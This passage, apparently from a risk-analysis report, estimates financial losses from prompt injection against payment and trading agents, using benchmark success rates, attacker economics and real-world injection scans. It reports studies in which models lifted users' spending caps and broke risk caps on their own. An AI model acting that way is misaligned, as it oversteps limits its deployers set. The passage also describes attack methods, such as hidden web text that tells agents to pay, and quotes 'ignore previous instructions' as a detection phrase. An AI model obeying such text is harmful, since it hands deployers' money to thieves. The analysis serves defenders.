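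Differences in success rates between scenarios don't change the expected number of successes if the average rate stays the same. The computer-use test had 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and the average would be the same if each success had come from a different scenario. An expected annual loss based on the average rate is therefore still correct for a deployer whose situation is a random draw from those in the test. But unequal rates concentrate the losses, so fewer deployers suffer any theft, and those who do are likely to suffer several.

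### A model for unequal success rates

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with unequal rates by treating the success rate itself as unknown. The rate varies between situations according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The number of successes in a series of attempts then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given average, smaller parameters mean more unequal rates. The chance of a breach becomes:

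P(breach in *k* attempts) = 1 − [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)]

Each bracket is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. The brackets get closer to 1 as failures accumulate, whereas in the simple formula every bracket equals 1 − *p*.

Two measurements are enough to determine the two parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for fifteen give *a* ≈ 0.146 and *b* ≈ 4.56. As a check, *a*/(*a* + *b*) is 0.146/4.706, or 3.1%, and multiplying the fifteen brackets gives an 80.0% chance that every attempt fails. With these parameters, the success rate is below 0.1% in about half of all situations and above 10% in about one in ten.

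A deployer can also use the model to update the expected success rate after each attempt. After *k* failures, the expected success rate of the next attempt is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*), so fifteen failures lower it from 3.1% to 0.7%. A success on the first attempt raises it to (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1), or 20%. One confirmed success is therefore strong evidence that the workflow itself is vulnerable, even if the vendor's average rate is low.

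After 100 attempts, the chance of a breach is about 38% under the fitted model, compared with 96% under the simple formula. The simple formula reaches 38% after about 15 attempts.

### How far the curve can be extended

The 38% figure is much less certain than the arithmetic behind it. A model with two parameters can usually match two measurements exactly, so the good fit doesn't show that success rates follow a beta distribution. Other distributions match the same two measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol and give different predictions only for further attempts.

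| Assumed pattern of success rates | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% of situations have a rate of 14%, the rest are immune | 3.1% | 20% | 22% |
| Beta distribution | 3.1% | 20% | 38% |
| 1.8% of situations always fail, the rest have a rate of 1.4% | 3.1% | 20% | 75% |

An earlier Gray Swan benchmark measured Claude Opus 4.5 at three numbers of attempts, which allows a rare test of such an extrapolation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A beta distribution fitted to the first two figures predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, which is closer than the simple formula's 99% but still 22 percentage points too high. The pattern with immune situations predicts 61%, only 2 points too low. One model on one benchmark is too little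 evidence for preferring that pattern elsewhere, but the result suggests that some situations in that benchmark were close to immune to its attacks.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues had already found that breach rates rise slowly with the number of attempts. They made many attempts at each harmful request and took the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. This quantity followed a power law, meaning that it changed by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts doubled.

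This was puzzling because the same quantity falls exponentially for any single request, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average falls slowly because of the hardest requests. If enough of them have success rates very close to zero, some always remain unbroken. A beta distribution can have this property too. With the parameters fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol, each doubling of attempts lowers the chance that all of them fail by only about a tenth, so even 1,000 attempts would give a 55% chance of a breach.

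The shape of the curve may also depend on the strength of the attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives both shapes from one theoretical model. The chance that every attempt fails declines as a power law when the attack pushes the language model weakly towards unsafe answers, and exponentially when the push is strong enough. Jailbreak tests on four Claude and GPT models agreed qualitatively with the theory. If indirect injections behave in the same way, a deployer who relies on a curve fitted to weak attacks would underestimate the chance that repeated strong attacks succeed.

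Estimating the chance for fewer attempts than the test included is much safer. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses an exact formula for this. If *s* of *M* recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that *N* of them picked at random include at least one success is:

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

Suppose a deployer makes 200 different attempts against its own invoice workflow and three succeed (invented figures). A thief who picked 15 of those 200 at random would have a 1 − C(197, 15)/C(200, 15), or 21%, chance of a breach, where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *M*. The calculation needs no assumption about how success rates vary, but it covers only attacks like the 200 in the test.

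### Rates that already include fifteen attempts

Some published rates give only the chance of success within several attempts. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it says it funds itself, without money from the developers it tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. The news site iAfrica reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says the 15 attacks were all different.

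The loss formula needs a success rate per attempt, and these figures only give limits on it. If every situation had the same rate, a 2.3% chance of success within 15 attempts would mean 0.16% per attempt. If rates differ between situations, the average is higher, up to 2.3% if attacks always succeed in a few situations and never in the rest. For Nemotron, the limits are 17% and 94%.

A deployer who assumes equal rates therefore gets the lowest rate per attempt that fits the published figure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this assumption would turn a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts into 1.5% per attempt, about half the measured 3.1%. The expected annual loss would be too low by the same factor. If a vendor publishes only the success rate within 15 attempts, the deployer should ask for the rate for a single attempt.

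The ranking is still useful, because the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large for such details to reverse. But Argon's 2.3% shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% from July. The tracker's list of changes refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, and the attacks or scenarios may have changed since Anthropic's test.

### A firm with one weak workflow

The low average success rate in the computer-use test is a poor guide to a particular deployer's risk, because none of the 14 scenarios had a rate near it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays through a bank's website and again receives 40 poisoned invoices a year (an invented number). At the average rate of 0.54%, it should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year, and the simple formula gives a 19% chance of at least one. But the rate was 7.5% in one scenario (15 of 200 attempts) and zero in the other 13.

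If the manufacturer's workflow resembles the weak scenario, 40 attempts give a 96% chance of a breach, with about three successes expected. If it resembles one of the others, the manufacturer will probably have no breach from attacks of this kind. The average of 0.2 describes neither case. A manufacturer with only one such workflow can't spread its risk over the other 13 scenarios, so it has to test its own workflow to find out which kind it has.

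When a firm runs many workflows, its risk depends on how a thief distributes attempts among them. A thief who divided 40 attempts evenly among 14 workflows like those in the test would make only about three against the weak one, for a 20% chance of a breach. If the thief knew or discovered which workflow was weak and sent all 40 attempts there, the chance would be 96%. In that case, the firm's exposure depends on its weakest workflow, and the published average understates it by including the 13 strong ones.

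Success rates can vary as much between attackers' tasks as between workflows. CAISI found that some of its five malicious tasks succeeded much more often than the 57% average and others much less often. Running a harmful script, which could enable many other attacks, was one that often succeeded. CAISI recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the average. Tests of a payment agent should measure the rate for changing a supplier's stored bank details separately from the rate for altering one payment.

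A safeguard may also help some workflows and leave others exposed. When Anthropic added scanning of incoming content to the coding test, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of breached scenarios fell from 13 to 4. Because both fell by about two thirds, the number of successes per breached scenario hardly changed, at between three and four in 200 attempts. The scanner seems to have protected some scenarios almost completely and done little in the rest, although with only four breached scenarios left, the pattern may be partly chance. A deployer in one of those four would have benefited much less than the average improvement suggests.

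### Attackers who learn

Unequal success rates make the simple formula too pessimistic. An attacker who learns can make it too optimistic, because *p* then rises during the campaign. If the successive attempts have success rates *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of a breach is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

If each of 50 attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%. If the rate starts at 0.5% and doubles after every ten attempts, reaching 8% for the last ten, that chance is 80% (the rates are invented). Most of the danger in the second case comes from the final attempts, and a test that stopped after ten would give a 5% chance in both cases.

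CAISI's experiments show how much attackers can raise their success rate by learning. With the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one set of office tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest attack from the standard test set had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments that had not been used to develop them. A thief could therefore develop much of an attack on a copy of a similar agent and send the victim only the finished version, so the victim would see few failed attempts beforehand.

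Newer defences are harder to beat, but repeated attempts can still succeed. Zorz reports that with the training method PIPETTE, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on a standard test. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, but those tasks were preselected as weak spots, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

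Cisco tested persistence in ordinary chat, where the attacker types directly to the model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) lists tactics such as adopting a persona, rephrasing a refused request and escalating gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports results for 15 models, based on 6,986 prompts in 1,456 longer conversations, or about five prompts per conversation. Single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, while the longer attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time. Five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate would succeed at least once only about 13% of the time.

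Not every model in the study followed this pattern. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.6% with single prompts to 16.2% with longer attacks, close to what five independent attempts would give. The rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so the longer attacks must have differed from the single prompts in more than the number of attempts. The study shows that repeated attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts, but its rates shouldn't be used in a loss estimate for an invoice agent, because an attacker in a chat sees each refusal and can build on earlier replies. The sender of an invoice may see only whether a payment arrives, and the agent may process each invoice without any memory of the last.

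Attackers also differ in skill. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) had at least one success. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, although a few very active people may have sent most of them. A deployer can't tell in advance whether an attacker is among the skilled quarter, so one attacker's failures are weak evidence that the next will fail.

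When enough people make enough attempts, somebody usually succeeds. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with 50 agents from ten leading developers. Participants produced about one policy violation in every 25 chats, and they broke every agent. The 60,000 total violations imply roughly 1.5 million chats, or an average of 30,000 per agent. If every chat had just a 0.01% chance of success, 30,000 chats would give a 95% chance of at least one breach of a given agent.

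### Detection that ends a campaign

The attacker in Anthropic's tests could fail 199 times and try again. The system card notes that real attackers seldom have this freedom, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The effect is easy to add to the formula. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting the deployer, who then shuts the attacker out. An attacker who continues until success or detection achieves a breach with probability:

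P(breach) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*]

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and none are detected, 200 independent attempts give a 63% chance of a breach, and an attacker who never gives up will eventually succeed. If the deployer notices one failed attempt in a hundred and then stops the campaign, that persistent attacker's chance falls to 33%. If it notices one in twenty, the chance falls to 9%. Both detection rates are invented. The chance depends on the ratio of the detection rate (*d*) to the success rate (*p*), so even a low detection rate can stop most campaigns if it is much higher than the success rate.

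The benefit depends on two conditions that many deployments may not meet. The first is that somebody learns of the failed attempts. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction, pays the correct supplier and reports nothing prevents one theft but lets the attacker try again undetected. A filter that deletes the instruction without recording it has the same drawback.

Detection limits the risk only if the deployer then shuts the attacker out. If the deployer only blocks the sender's address, the attacker can start again from a new one. Ten addresses, each with a 9% chance of a breach before detection, give a 62% chance overall if the deployer never connects them, almost the same as for 200 attempts without detection. The deployer can avoid this by doing more than blocking addresses, for example by searching other incoming documents for the same hidden text or stopping automatic payments while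 it investigates.

### Six thousand failed emails

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions told it never to disclose credentials, run commands or change its own files because of anything in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret.

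This is good evidence that casual attacks on a well-instructed model now rarely work. If the average success rate had been 0.1%, the chance of 6,000 independent failures would have been about one in 400. But participants averaged only about three attempts each, so most had little opportunity to learn from the assistant's responses. The challenge also tested only one situation, and success rates differ so much between situations that the 6,000 failures are much weaker evidence about an agent with different tools and a different job.

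An invoice agent is harder to protect than the assistant, which never needed to reveal its secret to do its work, so its owner could forbid disclosure outright. An invoice agent has to act on the amounts and account numbers in the documents it receives. Its owner can forbid changes to stored bank details, but can't tell it to ignore the payment information in an invoice. Willison was impressed by the result, but still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

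The challenge also cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the assistant's email account because of the volume of incoming mail. A thief who needed thousands of emails to find a working attack would probably have triggered the same suspension. A thief who had developed the attack elsewhere, as CAISI's team did with its office tasks, might need only a few emails.

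## Estimating how often attackers will try

Every loss estimate for the manufacturer so far uses an invented figure of 40 poisoned invoices a year. This is the hardest input to replace with a real number, because no laboratory test can show how many thieves will target a given firm.

Scattered and targeted attempts need separate estimates. In a scattered attempt, an attacker leaves text on a web page or in mass email for any agent that happens to read it. In a targeted attempt, the attacker chooses one deployment and runs a campaign against it. Deployers can count scattered attempts in their own logs. Most will see too few targeted campaigns to estimate a rate that way, so that estimate has to start from what an attacker stands to gain.

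### Pages that ask agents for money

The web pages that Zscaler found in July 2026 are scattered attempts. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as documentation for a Python library. Its operator had filled it with search keywords so that a coding agent looking for help with the library would probably find it. Text outside the visible page told the agent to clear an error by buying a $3 developer licence, by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. Zscaler linked the operator to ten code repositories, each leading to a similar site. According to SC Media, those sites used pretexts including copyright disputes and market analyses.

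Zscaler then tested 26 models in an agent that had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and four of them paid. The wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts, which Zscaler thinks may come from earlier attacks. The finding shows that somebody is trying to rob agents this way, but not that an agent outside the test has paid.

Forcepoint, another security firm, found ten injections on live sites in April 2026, including one that sought a $5,000 PayPal transfer, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. We can't calculate a rate from searches like these unless the researchers also count the harmless pages they checked.

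### What larger scans found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) counts prompt injections on web pages. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. Injections remained on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl, so an agent may encounter many injections or none, depending on which sites it visits.

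Few of the injections would have cost anybody money. The researchers added injections found through two search services for internet-connected machines, then classified all 15,387 by aim, sometimes giving one text several labels. About 58% were meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it output nonsense. Another 27% were instructions not to reuse the page's content, 20% were meant to expose automated visitors, and 10% promoted a product, person or source. Thirteen were meant to obtain secrets, and the classification has no category for payments.

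The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models in four page formats, asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). A summariser has no payment tool, so this rate is of little use for estimating theft.

Google searched several monthly web crawls, each containing two to three billion pages, for known injection phrases. A model then judged the intent of the matches before human reviewers examined them. Google's analysts mostly found pranks, search-ranking tricks, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. The few injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files looked to them like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google reported that malicious finds rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts.

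Both scans miss injections that use unfamiliar wording, sit behind logins, or are shown only to AI agents. They probably undercount attempts by serious thieves the most, since thieves have more reason than pranksters to avoid stock phrases.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) avoided the wording problem by looking for text that people can't see. They scanned 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found hidden instructions to AI models in 2,281 of these, but two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Attacks on somebody else's agent accounted for 43, or one in every 3.3 million items scanned. Six of the 43 sent data to services that security researchers favour, so some may have been tests. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools,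 eight worked on the smallest model and none on the other four.

### From a share to a yearly count

For scattered attempts, the calculation is short:

Attempts a year = outside documents read a year × share that carry injected instructions

Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads 20,000 outside documents a year (an invented figure). Forty poisoned invoices would then be 0.2% of them. The table replaces that share with published ones and keeps the central success rate of 2.3% and the other invented figures. The highest share comes from a study, cited by Nakibly and Babo, that found injections in about 1% of real resumes.

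| Source of the share | Share of documents | Attempts a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on GitHub | 0.3 per million | 0.006 | $8 |
| Web pages | 8 per million | 0.16 | $210 |
| Invented | 0.2% | 40 | $52,000 |
| Resumes | 1% | 200 | $260,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, far more than estimates of attack success rates do. Incentives probably explain much of the gap. Job applicants know that a model may screen them, and a single favourable decision is worth a lot to them. Advertisers are in a similar position, and Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has observed an injection meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. The owner of an ordinary web page usually has no particular agent in mind and nothing to gain from manipulating one.

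Invoices are like resumes in that the sender expects someone to process them and gains from the result. But a person caught stealing through invoices may go to prison, while a job applicant who is caught loses an offer. The true share of invoices that contain injections could be almost anywhere between the web and resume figures, and a deployer can only narrow that range by checking its own documents. The deployer of a browsing agent likewise has to check the pages its agent visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites, which agents may visit most, but the operator of the site Zscaler reported tried to raise its search ranking.

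The deployer should draw a random sample of documents as they arrived, before any filter removed text, and extract everything the model would see. In an invented example, if 2,000 sampled documents contain four injections, the share is 0.2%, and the 95% interval is about 11 to 100 attempts a year. The interval should be wider if one sender wrote all four. Eleven of the 43 GitHub attacks, for example, came from one account on one day.

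People need to check what an automated detector flags. In the GitHub study, reviewers checked by hand 1,019 items that the stronger of the two classifiers had labelled as attacks, and they agreed on only 32. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the classifier had labelled as something milder. Reviewers should also record what each injection is meant to make the agent do. An injection meant to make the agent write a poem is an attempt in the broad sense, but it shouldn't be counted in a loss estimate that multiplies the number of attempts by $300,000.

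### The attacker's sum

Logs describe the attempts that have come, while targeted attacks depend on whether the next one would pay. For an attacker who cares only about money, an attempt pays when:

Chance of success × money kept > cost of the attempt

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the attacker keeps $5,000 (invented figures), the left side is $0.50, so an attempt is profitable on average if it costs less than that. An attempt counts as a success here only if the attacker ends up with money to spend, so the probability of success is lower than the attack success rate. The attacker also keeps less than the victim loses if someone has to be paid to launder the money.

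The manufacturer looks like a very profitable target by this measure. With a 2.3% attack success rate, and with its checks and recoveries as assumed earlier, about 0.43% of poisoned invoices lead to a loss. A thief who kept half of the average $300,000 would earn roughly $650 per invoice sent. Sending one costs far less, yet only 40 arrive each year, so either the figures overstate the thief's earnings or few thieves have noticed the opportunity. A deployer whose own figures show such a gap between an attack's return and its cost should expect the number of attempts to grow.

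Much of an attacker's cost comes before the first attempt, and a scattered attack spreads that cost over many readers. If a page like the one Zscaler reported costs $30 to set up (an invented figure) and earns $3 per payment, it needs ten payments to break even. At a success rate of 1% per visit, that takes an average of 1,000 visits from agents that can pay. The operator of the page Zscaler reported also showed the payment request to human developers, and any payments from them would reduce the number of agent visits needed.

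A security test could directly measure what an attack costs. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader compare model security to cryptography, where nobody can prove that no attack exists, so "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack takes more computing. Their automated attacker keeps revising an injection until it works or a fixed budget runs out. If a vendor reported the average spending per working injection in such a test, a deployer could compare it with what a thief might take from the deployer's accounts. But the automated attacker can rewind the agent after each failure, so a real attacker would usually have to spend more.

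### Larger balances attract better attacks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief can send ten stock injections for almost nothing, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Spending $2,000 to study the agent first would raise the chance to 1% per attempt. If the thief could keep $5,000 from a successful attack, ten studied attempts would bring in an expected $500, which is less than the study costs. The thief would therefore send only the stock injections, and the expected theft would be $5. If the thief could keep $100,000, the studied attempts would bring in an expected $10,000, and the study would be worth doing. A 20-fold increase in the money within reach would thus raise the expected theft 2,000-fold. A formula that held the success rate at 1 in 10,000 would give an expected theft of only $100.

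More thieves will also find the larger sum worth pursuing, so losses become more frequent as well as larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine of a firm's agents can each lose $1,000 and each face ten attempts a year, while a tenth can lose $100,000 and faces 500. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average amount at stake would understate the firm's expected loss by a factor of almost eight, even if every attempt had the same chance of success. The firm should therefore estimate attempts separately for each level of spending power.

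The GitHub attacks fit this pattern but don't prove it. Six large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, run 19 of the 43 targeted projects. Those companies were also among the first to let AI agents sort bug reports in public, so visibility may explain the concentration just as well as value does.

### Do real attackers know enough?

Even if the calculation is right, it may not describe real thieves. In the tests behind published success rates, attackers often knew the agent's tools and could fail hundreds of times. A thief who writes to an accounts department may not know whether an agent reads the mail, and every failed attempt risks exposure.

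The GitHub study is the best available check on the part of this objection about attackers' knowledge. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields. The attackers could only have learned those names by reading the project's published configuration, so some attackers do study their targets when they can. A manufacturer doesn't publish its payment agent's configuration, so the study is less relevant to outsiders who might attack the agent. Keeping the configuration private offers less protection against former employees, or against suppliers who can see which invoices get paid and how fast.

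Fear of detection seems to have done little to deter the GitHub attackers. Where the attacker's account still existed, its median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, so most of these were not throwaway accounts. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the text. Somebody stealing money runs a larger risk of being caught, because the payment goes to an account that may identify them.

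That risk counts as one of the thief's costs. If one attempt in 100 loses the thief a bank account worth $200 (invented figures), the average attempt costs an extra $2. This is enough to stop the $0.50 attack but not to deter a thief who expects $650 per invoice. The risk therefore deters attacks on agents with little to steal, but matters less as the balance grows. For planning, a reasonable rule is to assume no targeted campaigns if the expected takings fall clearly short of the costs, and at least one a year if they exceed them. The chance of a breach within a campaign then depends on the number of attempts and the odds of detection.

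### A rate from years without a loss

Many firms will have no loss events to count. If loss events occur independently at an average rate of *λ* per agent-year (one agent running for one year), the chance of none in *T* agent-years is e^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound then follows as it did for tests without a success:

*λ* ≈ 3/*T*

A firm that has run three agents for two years without a loss has six agent-years of data, so its bound is 0.5 loss events per agent-year, or 1.5 a year for all three agents. The manufacturer's first estimate was 0.12 loss events a year. The bound would fall to that level after 25 agent-years without a loss.

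The same kind of upper bound applies when a search of documents finds no attacks. Nakibly and Babo found none in the README files (introductory pages) of 250,000 newly created GitHub projects, so the bound is 12 per million. They had earlier found attacks in four READMEs from two million popular projects, or two per million. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain none 61% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that new projects are safer than popular ones, or support the researchers' conclusion that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects.

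The bound is too pessimistic to serve as an average. A gamma prior gives a more usable figure. It is a curve over the possible rates with two parameters, *α* and *β*, which act like *α* earlier events in *β* earlier agent-years. After *x* real events in *T* agent-years, the expected rate is:

(*α* + *x*) / (*β* + *T*)

The deployer sets *α*/*β* to its estimate from the loss formula and chooses *β* according to how much it trusts that estimate. The table starts from 0.12 and adds six agent-years.

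| Weight of the estimate (*β*) | *α* | Rate after no events | Rate after one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent-year | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 6 agent-years | 0.72 | 0.060 | 0.14 |
| 25 agent-years | 3 | 0.097 | 0.13 |

After quiet years, a small *β* gives the lowest rate in the table, although a deployer that distrusts its estimate might choose one to be careful. Six quiet agent-years are weak evidence and don't justify cutting an estimate by a factor of seven. Keeping *β* at least as large as *T* limits the cut to half, which would lower the manufacturer's expected annual loss from $36,000 to no less than $18,000.

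### When quiet years stop counting

A year with no recorded losses counts in full only if the firm would have noticed any loss that occurred. If it would notice only half of losses, six agent-years without a recorded loss count as three, and the upper bound on the loss rate doubles from 0.5 to one per agent-year.

Years without a loss also count as evidence only if the agent was worth attacking. Two such years at a $500 spending limit may only mean that thieves saw too little to gain. When the limit rises to $100,000, the firm should reset *T* to zero and estimate targeted campaigns again from the attacker's profit calculation. It can keep its count of scattered attempts, because the people who planted those malicious texts never knew the limit. A new model, a new source of documents or a published attack that works on the agent can also make the old record irrelevant, even if the limit stays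 the same.

If attempts are becoming more common, older years without a loss are weaker evidence about today's risk. Google found a 32% rise over three months, which would mean a tripling each year if it continued. The last two years without a loss would then count as only 0.8 agent-years at today's rate of attack, and the upper bound for a single agent would rise from 1.5 to 3.7 loss events a year. That extrapolation rests on one comparison of web crawls. Nakibly and Babo counted 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks per month in new GitHub bug reports and proposed changes from June to September 2026, and saw no clear trend.

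## Estimating the cost of one successful attack

The amount of money an agent can reach determines whether it is worth a thief's time to study, and it also caps what the deployer can lose. The manufacturer's estimates have used an invented average of $300,000 per loss event. That average needs evidence behind it, because it can cover thefts ranging from a few thousand dollars to several million. The largest possible loss is the easiest part to estimate, because it depends on the deployer's own systems and requires no data on past thefts.

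### The largest reachable loss

The largest reachable loss is the most a hijacked agent could cost before somebody stopped it. To find it, the deployer lists every tool the agent can call and, for each one, the most a single call can move, how many calls the agent could make before anyone noticed, and whether the firm could undo them. The table does this for the manufacturer, with invented figures.

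| Tool | Most per action | Actions before discovery | Reachable loss | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice without approval | $10,000 | 200 | $2 million | Sometimes, within hours |
| Refund a customer | $500 | 1,000 | $500,000 | Rarely |
| Buy supplies by company card | $2,000 | 60 | $120,000 | Often, through a dispute |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $0 | 1 | $8 million | The record yes, the payments seldom |

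The amount per action is a poor guide to how much an attack can cost. Losses from $500 refunds can be four times those from $2,000 card purchases, because the agent issues refunds all day and nobody reviews them for weeks. Payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, so a hijacked agent would split a large sum into smaller payments. At 40 payments of $10,000 a day, it could send out $2 million in five working days without approval.

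The largest reachable loss comes through a tool that does not move money itself. The manufacturer pays its largest supplier $4 million a month, and if those payments went to a thief, the supplier would complain after about two months. Until then, a manager would approve each transfer because the supplier is genuine and the amount is correct.

A list of payment tools would also miss some of the ways an agent can misdirect money. An agent that can add suppliers to the approved list and pay approved suppliers can combine the two to pay anyone. Even an agent that can only write emails can tell customers to send their next payment to a new account.

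A limit belongs in the table only if the agent can't change or ignore it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), Ling, Han and Wang gave eight models a portfolio to manage, with a return target and a cap on risky positions written into their instructions. With no attacker present, two of the models broke the cap in more than 90% of the trades they executed, and two others did so in more than 30%. All eight refused when the user openly asked them to break it. The manufacturer's $10,000 approval limit therefore counts if the bank enforces it, but not if it is only in the agent's prompt.

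If one attacker could use all four tools, and the manufacturer's accounts could fund the payments, the largest possible loss would be about $10.6 million. Most thefts would be far smaller.

### Positions that can lose more than they cost

A payment agent can lose no more than it can send, but the loss from a bad trade depends on what the price does afterwards. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a stock position and one fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. As an invented example, if an agent holds $1 million of stock, sells it all after a 15% fall, and the price then fully recovers, the loss is $150,000 rather than $1 million.

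A trader who sells options can lose more than they put in. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer can lose only what the option cost. The seller collects that money but must buy the shares at the fixed price if the buyer exercises the option, even if the shares have become worthless.

In a second study, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) show how a small change can make a safe position dangerous. An agent sells a put at $100 a share, buys another at $95, and collects a net $1 a share. If the stock collapses, the agent must buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses at most $4 a share, or $400 per contract. If it leaves out the second put, it can lose $99 a share, or $9,900 per contract. An unprotected seller of a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares, faces unlimited losses because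 the share price can rise without limit.

"Unbounded" refers to that missing limit, not to the likely size of the loss. If the stock in the example fell to $80 (an invented price), the unprotected put would lose $1,900 and the protected pair would lose $400. But losses can exceed the money in the account. After the price of natural gas jumped 18% in 2018, a fund that had sold unprotected options told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more.

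An attacker can influence the agent with true text that contains no instructions. For example, the text may describe the second put as an expense that rarely pays off. That description is usually true, but an agent that reads it may drop the protection. Such text falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection, and a filter that searches for planted commands won't detect it, but the deployer loses as much as if the agent had followed a planted command.

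The attacker also doesn't receive the $9,900. To profit, the attacker has to take the other side of the agent's trades. Wang and Saxena describe an attack that prompts the agent to buy a rarely traded option, which the attacker then sells to it at an inflated price. Each theft is small, and the attacker can repeat it. An attacker who wants money may therefore prefer many small thefts, so an attack frequency estimated from the attacker's profit shouldn't be multiplied by the largest reachable loss.

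### How 26 options agents scored

To see how many real systems could suffer such losses, Wang and Saxena scored 26 options agents and interfaces on 18 safeguards. They included all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub. They also included nine less popular projects, chosen for their varied designs.

Wang and Saxena gave a system full marks for a safeguard only if the system's public documentation or code showed that something outside the model enforced it. They gave partial marks if the safeguard was optional, if it relied on the model to follow an instruction, or if the agent could clear it. They then worked out the worst possible loss from the kinds of orders each system could place, counting no loss for systems that could only advise or veto.

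| Property | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can trade without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforces a limit outside the model before each order | 10 of 22 |
| Computes and enforces a maximum loss before each order | 4 of 22 |
| Authenticates its sources or cross-checks market data | 0 of 26 |

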